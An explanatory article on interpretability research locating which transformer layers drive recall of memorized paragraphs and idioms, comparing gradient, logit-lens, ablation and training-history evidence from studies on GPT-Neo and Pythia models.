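# Which transformer layers carry signals for recalling memorized paragraphs and idioms

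## How to tell what a layer contributes to a prediction

Large language models learn by predicting the next fragment of text in a large collection of documents, and they can reproduce some of those documents word for word. Given the opening of a common software licence or a familiar idiom, a model will often complete it exactly. Researchers study this behaviour, called memorization, because it can expose private or copyrighted text and because it is a fairly clean case of a model retrieving something it learned. Some of this research tries to find where in the model the retrieval happens. A language model is a stack of layers that process text in order, with 12 to a few dozen layers in the models discussed here. The lower layers are roughly the first third, counted from the input, and the upper layers are roughly the last third. Published studies disagree about which layers are responsible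 for recall, partly because they measure different things.

### One token's path through the model

Most of these models are decoder transformers, the design behind chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given the unfinished phrase "play it by", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Long or rare words take several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching these methods to non-experts, gives the example of a Llama model that splits "Colosseum" into four. A lookup table called the embedding then turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers.

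From then on every token position has its own running vector, known as the residual stream. Layers work by adding to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update in a form that comes to this:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, A(ℓ) is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and M(ℓ) is the output of its MLP, which takes the stream as input after A(ℓ) has been added.

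Attention heads move information between positions. At the position of "by", a head compares a "query" vector computed there with "key" vectors computed at that position and every earlier one. The softmax function turns these comparisons into weights that sum to one. The head uses the weights to mix the positions' "value" vectors and adds the result to the stream at "by". Without heads, the model would have to continue from "by" alone, without information from "play" or "it". The MLP layer handles each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back to the original size. Many researchers associate MLP layers with storing facts and heads with moving information, though studies have linked memorization to both.

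After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If "ear" has the highest probability, the model outputs "ear", appends it to the text and runs again for the next token.

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final vector equals the original embedding plus the vectors added by all the layers. Layer 9's literal contribution is the vector it added, but this doesn't capture its effect on later layers, which compute their own additions from the stream they receive. A small change at layer 2 can alter everything added after it, so researchers rely on less direct measurements.

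### What counts as memorized

A study of recall needs text that the model has memorized. Researchers usually test for this by checking whether the model continues a training passage exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives a standard definition. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k-token passage in the training data and the model produces it when prompted with that passage, choosing the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding). For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, it has memorized them in this sense. The prompt is called the prefix, and the text the model must reproduce is the continuation.

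Memorization tests commonly give a model 50 tokens of a text and require the next 50, or give it 32 and require the next 32. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) used the 50-token setting in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers, reproduced the continuation for 442 of 13,450 paragraphs from the Pile, a public training collection. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) used the 32-token setting on the Pythia family of open models in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, partly to limit computation. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) lists both settings in earlier work, along with prefixes as long as 500 tokens. Prefixes of 32 or 50 tokens are a compromise, since a very short prefix leaves many valid continuations open and a very long one can make the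 task trivial (*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, 2025).

One wrong token out of 50 means a sequence fails the test. Results are also somewhat hard to reproduce. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) re-ran sequences from the published list of text memorized by Pythia, and about 10 to 20% failed. They suspect that small numerical differences between machines and implementations are the cause.

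Some studies therefore also record partial matches, but they count them differently. Biderman and colleagues measure the share of continuation tokens that match the true text at the same position. In one of their made-up examples, the true text has Jane Doe living in the United States and the model writes that John Doe lives in the United Kingdom, which scores 0.7. Stoehr and colleagues count matching tokens only up to the first mismatch, so the same output would score zero. They use this count to choose control paragraphs, which the model does not reproduce, to show what ordinary prediction looks like. The controls are the 12,422 paragraphs with at most ten matching tokens. Another 586 paragraphs fall between the controls and the memorized paragraphs and belong to neither group.

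The length of the continuation also matters, because a capable model can guess a short one. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 written after the data ended. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorized. With 50-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74% and roughly 0.04%.

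Memorization is harder to show for idioms because a phrase like "play it by ear" leaves only one word to predict, and models often predict single words correctly in sentences they have never processed before. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses idioms that have only one correct last word, whatever the context, and whose last word can be predicted only from the whole phrase. Nothing in the literal meaning of "play it by" suggests a part of the body, so a model that predicts "ear" has very probably retrieved the phrase. This inference relies on the idiom's wording rather than on a match with known training data, which the paragraph test uses. Stoehr and colleagues note that memorization may need a different definition for such short spans.

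### Gradients, the logit lens and ablation

Gradients come from the way models learn. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make up its embedding table, heads and MLP layers, so as to lower a quantity called the loss. For a continuation of n tokens the loss is

L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(correct token | all tokens before it)

and it is small when the model gives the correct tokens high probability. The parameter gradient, ∂L/∂w, is the rate at which the loss changes as one weight w changes. If it equals 2, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002. Applied to a layer, the question is how much a slight change to its weights would affect the model's prediction of this particular passage. Stoehr and colleagues take the largest absolute gradient within each component of each layer, then compare the resulting profile for memorized paragraphs with the profile for controls.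 The comparison has to be about the shape of the profile, because control text produces larger gradients overall: the model predicts it less well to begin with. And a large gradient marks a sensitive weight, which need not be a weight that stores the passage.

With the logit lens, researchers leave the weights alone and look at the residual stream partway up. What would the model predict if the computation stopped at this layer? The method, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, follows from the additive structure. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it by writing the model's final scores as a function of the stream at layer ℓ,

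final scores = U · LayerNorm( h(ℓ) + everything the later layers add )

and then setting the later additions to zero:

logit lens at layer ℓ = U · LayerNorm( h(ℓ) )

U is the unembedding matrix, LayerNorm is the normalising step that precedes it, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Haviv and colleagues apply the same kind of projection to idioms and record the predicted word's probability and its rank among all candidates at each layer. A word can rank first even when its probability is low. For example, if "ear" has a probability of 0.04 after some layer and no other token exceeds 0.03, "ear" ranks first although 96% of the probability lies elsewhere. The lens can give misleading results for layers that hold information in a form the final step was not trained to decode, and Belrose and colleagues report that it works poorly on GPT-Neo, the model family Stoehr and colleagues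 studied.

Ablation is the most direct of the three. Researchers remove a component, commonly by setting its output or its weights to zero, and see whether the model can still produce the memorized text. However, a badly damaged model recalls nothing, even if the removed component had no specific role in recall. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL, choosing heads that the model did not need for predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. On the 32/32-token test, the number of memorized sequences the model reproduced fell from 5,540 to 473. Removing the same number of heads at random lowered the count further, to 330 on average, but it also raised perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, from about 10 to 147. With the selected heads removed, perplexity fell slightly, to 9.2. A count of lost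 passages therefore means little unless researchers also measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text. Even when that ability is intact, the removed component may have affected recall indirectly, through the layers above.

Activation patching is a related technique that replaces a vector with one from another prompt instead of with zeros. Lincroft and colleagues describe running "The Colosseum is in" with one internal vector taken from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that vector carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer.

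### Four meanings of "where the memory is"

A claim that a model recalls a phrase in certain layers could refer to the layers whose weights changed during training to fit the phrase, or to the layers where damage stops recall. It could also refer to the layer where the right word first ranks above the other candidates, or to the layers over which that word becomes probable.

Four papers could report four different locations for the same idiom and all be correct. In a hypothetical 24-layer model that completes "play it by" with "ear", training might have made the relevant changes mostly in layers 2 to 5. Under the logit lens, "ear" might become the top prediction at layer 13, with a probability that stays below 0.1 until layer 20 and then climbs to 0.7. Zeroing the MLP at layer 8 might stop the model from producing "ear", because later layers depend on that MLP's output. Nothing in the architecture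 prevents all of these results from holding at once.

Real models show such gaps. In Pythia-1B, Eichin and colleagues found that simulated training updates on memorized passages changed the input embeddings most. But when they zeroed the most influential weights there, prediction of control text broke down along with recall, so they concluded that the large changes were a by-product of training. Their method follows the model through checkpoints saved during training, as the first meaning requires. A gradient taken on the finished model shows where a change would affect the prediction now, which is only indirect evidence of where training made its changes.

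### The dispute

Stoehr and colleagues find that the gradients of memorized paragraphs are concentrated lower in the model than those of control text, and they single out an attention head near the bottom of GPT-Neo 125M. Haviv and colleagues also favour early retrieval, because in their idiom experiments the early layers make the memorized word the top prediction and the upper layers raise its probability. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) contrast this view with the work of Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, who reduced verbatim reproduction by switching off attention in the highest layers while the model otherwise kept its performance. Dentan and colleagues also cite Huang, Yang and Potts for the view that recall is too entangled with general language ability to be localized. The late rise in probability may not be specific to memorization, since *A Comparative Analysis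 of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports a similar burst for text the models had not memorized and attributes it mainly to the general process of producing output. Dentan and colleagues think the studies favouring early layers and those favouring upper layers examined different kinds of text, some predictable from the prefix and some not, and that each kind depends on different layers.

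## Memorized paragraphs: gradients shift toward the lower layers

The view that models recall whole paragraphs in their lower layers is based largely on a March 2024 study of GPT-Neo 125M by Stoehr and colleagues. They chose this model, the smallest in the GPT-Neo family, because it still memorizes a good deal of text and is small enough to inspect weight by weight. They number its 12 layers from 0 to 11. The lower layers are 0 to 3, and the upper layers are 8 to 11.

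Stoehr and colleagues filtered their data, so their 442 memorized paragraphs are not a random sample of what the model can recite. They removed paragraphs in which fewer than half the tokens were distinct, and every paragraph containing words such as "license", "copyright" or "software", because these words were far too common in the original collection. The examples they print include newsletter sign-up forms, a trademark notice from Major League Baseball and the navigation code of web pages. Dentan and colleagues later found that 54% of the samples were code. The 12,422 controls also come from the Pile, so both groups are training text. For the gradient analysis, Stoehr and colleagues used 50 paragraphs from each group.

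### How each component gets its score

Each layer of GPT-Neo 125M has 12 attention heads, with four weight matrices apiece (for queries, keys, values and output), and an MLP with two. That makes 50 components per layer and 600 in the whole model. The score of component c in layer ℓ is

s(ℓ, c) = max |∂L/∂w|, over all weights w in that component

where L is the loss on the 50 tokens of the continuation. If a component had only three weights, with gradients of 0.02, −0.3 and 0.1, its score would be 0.3.

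Taking the maximum makes the results easier to read but discards a lot of information. A matrix with one very sensitive weight outranks a matrix with thousands of moderately sensitive ones. A layer's total also mostly reflects attention, because 48 of its 50 components belong to attention heads, but Stoehr and colleagues report that the MLPs show the same shift toward the lower layers.

### A larger share of a smaller total

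Stoehr and colleagues describe this shift in ways that are hard to reconcile. In the abstract, they write that memorized paragraphs have larger gradients in the lower layers than non-memorized ones, but in the caption of the main figure, they write that memorized paragraphs have smaller absolute gradients there. In the text, they note that non-memorized paragraphs have larger gradients overall, and in the appendix, that memorized paragraphs have less gradient in total but tend to have more of it in the lower layers. The only reading that fits the numbers in their figures is that memorized paragraphs have smaller gradients in every layer, but a larger share of their total gradient is in the lower layers.

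Why the total is smaller follows from how the loss works. Take a single token, and write z(k) for the score, or logit, that the model gives to token k before softmax. If c is the correct token, the loss is

L = −log p(c) = −z(c) + log Σ exp z(k)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Now differentiate with respect to the correct token's logit. The first term gives −1. The second gives exp z(c) / Σ exp z(k), which is just p(c). So

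∂L/∂z(c) = p(c) − 1

For any other token k, the first term is zero and the derivative is p(k). *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) goes through the same steps. When the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.95, the derivative for that token has a size of 0.05. At a probability of 0.3, the size is 0.7, which is 14 times as large. At a probability of 1, it would be zero because there would be no error to correct.

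Every weight in the model inherits this factor. By the chain rule, the gradient of a weight w is

∂L/∂w = −(1 − p(c)) · r(w)

where r(w) is the amount by which a small increase in w raises the correct token's logit relative to the average of the other logits, weighted by their probabilities. The factor 1 − p(c) is the same for all layers. The factor r(w) can differ from layer to layer.

The lower layers' share of the total gradient can rise while their gradient falls, as an invented example shows. Suppose the correct token in control text has a probability of 0.3, and r is 2 in the lower half of a model and 8 in the upper half. The gradients are then 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 in the lower half and 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 in the upper half, so the lower half has 20% of the total. Suppose the probability in memorized text is 0.95, and r is 6 in the lower half and 4 in the upper half. The gradients are then 0.05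 × 6 = 0.3 and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The lower half's share has tripled to 60%, but its gradient is only about a fifth of what it was in the control text.

The real figures have the same form. In the appendix, Stoehr and colleagues print gradient sums for each layer and for four groups of paragraphs, sorted by how many of the 50 continuation tokens the model gets right before its first mistake. Grouped into thirds of the model, with each third's share of the row total, they come to this:

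| Tokens correct before first mistake | All layers | Lower (0–3) | Middle (4–7) | Upper (8–11) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 (controls) | 53.01 | 10.64 (20%) | 23.72 (45%) | 18.65 (35%) |
| 11–29 | 27.14 | 7.24 (27%) | 11.16 (41%) | 8.73 (32%) |
| 30–49 | 14.30 | 5.36 (37%) | 5.25 (37%) | 3.70 (26%) |
| 50 (memorized) | 9.71 | 4.08 (42%) | 3.61 (37%) | 2.02 (21%) |

Taken literally, the abstract's wording is wrong for all 12 layers. In layer 0, the gradient sum is 1.25 for controls and 0.56 for memorized paragraphs, and in layer 11 it is 3.47 and 0.27. The caption about lower absolute gradients is correct, but it omits that the same holds in the higher layers. From controls to memorized paragraphs, the gradient shrinks less in the lower layers, by a factor of 2.6 in the lower third compared with 9.2 in the upper third.

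The heat maps are easy to misread because each has its own colour scale. In the appendix, the scale for controls runs about ten times as high as the scale for memorized paragraphs, so a cell in layer 1 can look brighter on the memorized map and still represent a much smaller gradient. Later papers have repeated the finding in simplified form. Dentan and colleagues mention larger gradients in the lower layers, and *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* describes more gradient activity there. These descriptions are correct only if they refer to the lower layers' share of the total gradient.

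The shift toward the lower layers remains when layers 6, 7 and 8 are left out. These three layers account for over half of the control total, with layer 6 alone contributing 12.06, and their contribution is much smaller in memorized text. Of what remains, layers 0 to 5 have 61% in the controls and 81% in the memorized paragraphs. The two partly memorized groups also fall in order between the controls and the memorized paragraphs, so the pattern doesn't depend on which cutoff the researchers chose for memorization.

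### Memorization or confidence?

If memorized text differed from control text only in being better predicted, with r unchanged, the factor 1 − p(c) in the derivation would shrink the gradients in all layers by the same proportion, leaving their shares unchanged. This is approximate because a continuation has 50 tokens with 50 different probabilities. The shares moved a lot, so better prediction alone can't explain the shift, and something about the layers' relative influence on the output must also differ.

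It is unclear whether the gradient shift toward the lower layers reflects memorization, because the model also predicts the memorized paragraphs much better than the controls. Perhaps the gradients lean toward the lower layers for any text a model predicts with confidence, including text it has never encountered but can easily predict, such as a counting sequence. Testing this would require comparing memorized paragraphs with unmemorized ones of equally high probability, which Stoehr and colleagues did not do. The steady progression through the partly memorized groups doesn't settle the question, since both memorization and confidence increase down the table. Others could test this, since Stoehr (2024), in *Localizing and Controlling Paragraph Level Recitation*, published notebooks for the gradient analysis and a file of memorized paragraphs.

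### Changing only the high-gradient weights

Stoehr and colleagues also tested their gradients by changing some of the weights. They wanted the model to lose its memorized paragraphs and otherwise stay as it was, and they expressed this in a contrastive objective, an idea they adapted from work on image classifiers:

C(θ) = −L(memorized paragraph; θ) + KL(controls; θ, θ₀)

Here θ is the model's current weights and θ₀ is its original ones. The minus sign means that minimizing C raises the loss on the memorized paragraph. The KL divergence penalizes changes to the model's predictions on control text, and is zero when they match the original predictions. The researchers combined the gradients from 50 memorized paragraphs, each paired with a random batch of controls, and left out the embeddings, the unembedding matrix and the bias terms.

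They also used this objective to produce a third heat map, which resembles the others and again has the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 as its most prominent component. The objective as written makes this agreement almost inevitable, though they treat it as significant. Before any training step, θ equals θ₀ and the KL term is at its minimum, so it contributes nothing to the gradient until the weights move. The initial gradient of C is therefore the gradient of the loss on memorized text with the sign reversed, and the score ignores signs. The contrastive map thus adds little independent evidence about which weights matter.

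Stoehr and colleagues then selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients (on the order of 100,000 in a model of this size) and trained only those for 10 steps. For comparison, they repeated the training with all weights unfrozen and with a random 0.1%. Both the memorized paragraphs and the controls start at 50 matching tokens. For the controls, tokens are compared with the original model's output, because the model never reproduced the true text.

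In a further experiment they tried to overwrite each memorized continuation with a specific alternative, which they call editing, instead of merely making it unlikely. These are the average numbers of matching tokens in Stoehr and colleagues' figure for both experiments:

| Weights changed | Unlearning: memorized | Unlearning: controls | Editing: memorized | Editing: controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
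| All | 26.90 | 45.11 | 25.65 | 37.57 |
| Highest-gradient 0.1% | 26.75 | 45.84 | 33.65 | 38.67 |
| Random 0.1% | 49.80 | 44.86 | 49.80 | 44.86 |

Unlearning worked as well when it changed only a selected thousandth of the weights as when it changed all of them. Changing the selected weights was slightly better on both measures, but the margins are under one token and the paper gives no error estimates. Changing a random thousandth had almost no effect on the memorized paragraphs, so the choice of weights clearly mattered. No method came close to the stated goal of zero matching tokens, and on average the model still recited about the first half of each continuation before making a mistake.

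When random weights were changed, the controls lost about five tokens, while memorized text stayed nearly intact. Much of the controls' loss in the other unlearning runs may therefore occur because their continuations change easily under any disturbance, rather than because removing the memorized text harmed them.

Stoehr and colleagues conclude that editing only the selected 0.1% of weights works as well as editing all of them. The averages don't quite support this, because editing only the selected weights left eight more tokens of the memorized text in place. Editing also harmed the controls more than unlearning did. The random-weight results are the same to two decimals in both experiments, which suggests that the researchers ran that baseline once and reported it for both.

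This test doesn't directly show which layers matter. Stoehr and colleagues selected weights by gradient from across the model and do not report how many were in each layer. They also did not compare changing lower-layer weights with changing the same number of upper-layer weights. The experiment shows that high-gradient weights are an efficient place to intervene, but it supports the lower-layer view only to the extent that those weights are in the lower layers. The heat maps make that plausible but don't establish it.

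### A head that attends to rare tokens

Head 2 in layer 1, which stood out in the heat maps, is the third head in the second layer because the count starts at zero. Stoehr and colleagues examined this head closely on one memorized paragraph, a sign-up form for a politics newsletter called *The D.C. Brief*. At the position where the model begins its continuation, head 2 attended to "Washington", "Subscribe", "email" and "offers", while heads 3 to 11 in the same layer attended more to punctuation and common words. When the researchers took gradients with respect to the head's value vectors instead of its weights, similar words had the largest gradients.

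To test the impression on more text, they ranked each paragraph's 50 prefix tokens from rarest to most frequent, using token counts from their whole collection. They then summed the attention that each head in layer 1 gave to each rank over 1,000 paragraphs. For head 2, attention and frequency had a correlation of −0.97, the strongest negative correlation of any head in the layer.

That figure is less extreme than it sounds, because it describes 50 totals, each pooled over many paragraphs, and pooling averages out the variation between individual tokens. Also, when a word occurs several times in a prefix, its occurrences share a rank, and Stoehr and colleagues note that ranks near the frequent end often receive no attention for this reason. Those empty ranks would push the correlation down for any head. The other 11 heads had the same ties, so the contrast with them is better evidence than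 the figure itself.

Stoehr and colleagues hypothesize that head 2 may help the model identify a paragraph by its unusual words and use them to look up the rest, as a person might recognise a poem from two or three words. This would fit the head's early position in the model, because later layers could only retrieve a paragraph after it had been identified. But the 1,000 paragraphs were not limited to memorized ones, so head 2 appears to attend to rare tokens in text generally. That would be useful for many purposes, such as working out what a document is about.

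Stoehr and colleagues also never removed or retrained head 2 by itself, so its link to recall in GPT-Neo 125M is based on its gradients and attention pattern. Eichin and colleagues report that zeroing a single head removes most memorization in the smaller Pythia models, and they credit Stoehr and colleagues with a similar result from fine-tuning one head. However, Stoehr and colleagues fine-tuned the highest-gradient weights across the whole model.

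### Replacing one token of the prefix

If rare words identify a paragraph, changing one should disrupt recall. Stoehr and colleagues replaced the prefix tokens one at a time with a random token from the vocabulary and let the model continue. In the newsletter paragraph, replacing "email" reduced the number of matching tokens by 45, even though it comes about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix. They found similar trigger words in other memorized paragraphs, some early in the prefix.

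Such cases are exceptions, however. Memorized text was much harder to disturb than control text: replacing one token reduced the number of matching tokens by 12.19 in memorized paragraphs and 33.12 in controls, averaged over all positions in 50 paragraphs. The probabilities suggest that this is because control text often has several about equally likely continuations, so a slight change is enough to switch the model from one to another. Tokens near the end of the prefix had the largest effect, as one would expect with any text. The paper does not test whether rare tokens cause larger drops than common ones at the same distance, so the trigger words support the signature hypothesis mainly as individual examples.

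The count can also exaggerate the disruption. One paragraph, a subscription notice from the magazine *The Nation*, normally continues with "three actions in your inbox". After one change to the prefix, the model wrote "03 in your inbox" and then continued with the memorized text. That continuation scores zero because the count stops at the first mismatch. Other continuations did depart from the memorized text. With altered prefixes, the model continued the newsletter form with a plausible description of the newsletter, and the baseball notice with near-nonsense.

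Stoehr and colleagues also used the pairs of intact and altered prefixes for activation patching. They swapped the query, key and value vectors of single heads at the altered position between the two runs, in both directions, and measured how the loss changed at the first token where the two continuations differ. They report that patching identified different components than the gradient analysis did. In a related measurement, gradients with respect to activations at the altered token were largest in the keys and queries of layer 2, one layer above the rare-token head.

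The researchers also found that putting a vector from the altered run into the intact run changed the loss by at most about 0.08 on the scale of their figure, while the opposite swap changed it by up to about 0.6. A single corrupted vector therefore did little harm to a recall that was otherwise going well, which fits their statement that memorization is spread over many layers and components.

Patching and weight gradients disagree here, but they could both be right because they cover different things. A weight gradient covers all token positions and the whole 50-token continuation, while the patching experiment covered one position in the prefix and one output token, and did not include the MLPs. The disagreement still weakens the case for head 2. Stoehr and colleagues write that different methods point to similar components, but for this head the methods that agree are mostly different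 kinds of gradients, together with an attention pattern.

### One small model

All of these results come from a single model trained on one dataset, a limitation that Stoehr and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that researchers still disagree about how much gradients explain. They expect their methods to carry over to other open models such as Pythia, but the findings may not. Larger models memorize more and can spread that memorization across more layers and heads. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce their own single-head result in Pythia models of 1.4 billion parameters or more. GPT-Neo 125M was also trained only to predict text. Models trained further as assistants may memorize quite differently, and prompting them with the start of a paragraph may not be the right way to find out what they have memorized.

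## Training-history evidence for the lower layers

In September 2026, Eichin and colleagues published the strongest recent case for the lower layers. They followed the Pythia models through training, whereas Stoehr and colleagues took gradients on a finished model. At 33 checkpoints, they simulated a training step on a batch that included chosen texts, then calculated how much each weight's update changed the loss on those texts.

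### Three factors in a change of loss

A training step moves the model's weights from θ to θ′. For a text x, the resulting change in loss is

ℓ(θ′; x) − ℓ(θ; x) = Φ · (θ′ − θ)

where ℓ is the loss and Φ is the gradient of that loss, averaged along the straight line from θ to θ′. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers weight by weight and adding the results. Averaging makes the equation exact, whereas the gradient at the starting point alone would give only an approximation. In practice, the researchers average over 100 points on the line.

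The movement θ′ − θ is itself a sum of several parts. AdamW, the algorithm that trains Pythia, subtracts one vector for each training sequence in the batch, one for momentum from earlier steps, and one for weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly toward zero. If u is any one of these vectors, its influence on the loss is

I = −Φ · u = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

The length ‖Φ‖ is the text's sensitivity, or how strongly its loss responds to changes in the weights. The length ‖u‖ is the size of the update. The cosine is the alignment between Φ and u, and ranges from −1 to 1. The loss on x falls when the alignment is positive and rises when it is negative.

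For example, suppose a model has only two weights and Φ is (3, 4), so the sensitivity is 5. An update of (0.01, 0) has size 0.01 and alignment 0.6, and it lowers the loss by 5 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.03. An update of (0.04, −0.03) is five times as large, but its alignment is zero, so it leaves the loss unchanged. Training on other text can therefore move the weights a long way without disturbing a memorized passage, as long as the alignment of its updates stays near zero.

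*LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) divided changes in loss among a network's weights. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) also divided them among training texts, and the 2026 study adds the split into three factors. When the 2025 team tested the calculation on EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the simulated steps changed the loss by about 0.0006 on average, and the calculated influences reproduced this with an average error of less than a ten-thousandth of that amount. The team cautions, however, that the method is not designed to provide causal explanations.

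The most important quantity in the 2026 study is self-alignment, the alignment between a text's gradient and the update that the same text produces. In plain gradient descent with a very small step, self-alignment would be 1 for every text, because the update would point along the text's gradient. It is lower in Pythia because AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a measure of how large that weight's gradients have recently been, which changes the update's direction, and because the gradient changes during the step. A self-alignment of 0.3 means that an update of a given size lowers the text's loss less than a perfectly aligned one would, not that the model has absorbed 30% of the text.

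### Frequent and rare memorized text

Eichin and colleagues studied six Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and described the 1B model in most detail. They used the 32-token memorization test and took 32 sequences for each of four classes. They filtered out code and repetitive text, so the sample is mostly ordinary English.

The classes separate memorized text from controls, and frequent text from rare text. Text is frequent if its continuation occurs more than five times in the training data. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) set this cutoff in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, where they call frequent memorized text "recited" and rare memorized text "recollected". They chose it because a model's confidence distinguishes memorized from unmemorized text best at six copies, and hardly at all when there are many more.

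| Class | Copies in training data | Self-alignment in later training | Alignment with updates from other text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorized, frequent | More than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256 |
| Memorized, rare | Up to 5 | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Control, frequent | More than 5 | About 0.18 | Near zero |
| Control, rare | Up to 5 | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Eichin and colleagues describe the self-alignment of frequent memorized text as more than twice that of the controls, though this holds only near the top of its range. They conclude that memorized text reinforces itself unusually well when it appears in training, and that updates from other text keep pushing the model away from the frequent passages. The frequent passages would then need repetition to stay memorized, while rare ones would not, because other updates are, on average, unrelated to them.

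Other research supports the idea that a model's memory of repeated text fades. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers inserted passages 256 times into part of a model's training data, and the model's memory of them rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended, and then declined. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) proves that, in a simplified network, later training on other text erodes a memorized sequence, and that the erosion depends on how similarly the network's neurons respond to different texts. Eichin and colleagues also find that weight decay counteracts the memorization of frequent text. This fits *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), in which stronger weight decay consistently narrowed the gap between a model's loss on new text and its loss on training text. None of these three papers shows which layers the forgetting happens in.

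The rare class is more doubtful. Prashanth and colleagues found that natural-language text in this class is often legal or liturgical, which one would expect to be common, and they suspect that models memorize small differences between versions of a familiar text. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training, warns that text a model seems to have memorized after one exposure is often a template or a frequent pattern. A passage with few exact copies can have many near-copies, so repetition may be keeping the rare passages in memory too.

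The timing in Pythia-1B supports the same conclusion. The loss on rare memorized text falls below the loss on controls by about step 1,000 of 143,000. If copies are spread evenly through training, a text with five copies has only a few percent chance of having appeared by then, so most of this early gap can't come from memorizing those exact texts. They were probably easier to predict from the start, because their wording is conventional or because the model had already trained on something similar.

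### The controls and confidence

As with the GPT-Neo gradients, one difficulty is that the memorized texts are also more predictable. Eichin and colleagues roughly matched their controls for number of copies but not for predictability. They also took the controls from the end of the training data, so the rare controls were mostly new to the model at nearly every checkpoint. For most of training, the comparison is therefore closer to one between memorized and unfamiliar text than to one between memorized text and text the model had seen but not memorized.

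They did, however, test whether their measurements add predictive information beyond the loss. They used a linear classifier to predict, from a single checkpoint, which of the 128 sequences the finished Pythia-1B would memorize. At step 10,000, its accuracy was 84.4% with the loss alone, 75.0% with the decomposition alone, and 90.6% with both. Adding the decomposition to the loss meant that eight more sequences were classified correctly. The gain was larger in the 6.9B model, where accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.3%.

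Self-alignment was the strongest positive predictor when the classifier had only the decomposition, but it added little once the classifier also had the loss. The text's sensitivity and its alignment with other training text and with weight decay were still useful. So the measurements related to forgetting contain information that the model's confidence doesn't. The evidence for self-alignment is weaker, because much of the difference in self-alignment between memorized text and controls may come from how predictable the text is.

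### What happens in which layers

EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* lists 16 layers for Pythia-1B. Memorized text was most sensitive to changes in the lower layers throughout training, and its self-alignment was also highest there. Forgetting of frequent text was concentrated in layers 0 to 3, the first quarter of the model. In those layers, weight decay and updates from other text opposed frequent text much more than rare memorized text. However, Eichin and colleagues describe the influences as spread across the model, with distinct peaks.

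The peaks in sensitivity and self-alignment are partly the same result. For any layer r, the study defines its contribution to alignment in a way that works out to

(‖Φᵣ‖ / ‖Φ‖) × (‖uᵣ‖ / ‖u‖) × cos(Φᵣ, uᵣ)

where the subscript r restricts each vector to that layer's weights. The first ratio is the layer's share of the text's sensitivity. A layer with high sensitivity will therefore tend to contribute more alignment even if its update fits the gradient no better than in other layers. Defined this way, the contributions add up to the total, which is convenient, but they can't serve as independent confirmation of the sensitivity result.

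Frequent memorized text also had the highest overall sensitivity of the four classes, whereas in GPT-Neo memorized paragraphs had much smaller gradients than controls. The studies measured gradients differently. The Pythia loss covers all 64 tokens of a sequence, including the prefix supplied in the memorization test, while the GPT-Neo loss covers only the continuation. The Pythia figure is also the length of the full gradient, which depends on every weight, while the GPT-Neo scores use only the largest gradient in each component.

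Frequent memorized text had the highest sensitivity but produced the smallest updates. AdamW shrinks updates to weights that have recently had large gradients, so this combination suggests that the memorized passages depend on weights that also receive large gradients from other text. That would explain why training on other text keeps overwriting these passages.

The forgetting was weaker in larger models. Eichin and colleagues connect this to *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), which reports that larger models forget less during training, but they disagree with its other main finding, that larger models memorize faster.

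### Zeroing the most influential weights

Eichin and colleagues tested whether the weights they had identified matter for recall. They summed each weight's influence on the 64 memorized sequences over the checkpoints up to a given step, then set the most influential weights, excluding embeddings, to zero in the finished model. With influences summed through step 2,000, the model recalled almost none of the sequences after 0.02% of the weights in Pythia-1B were zeroed. With influences from later in training, zeroing 0.002% was enough.

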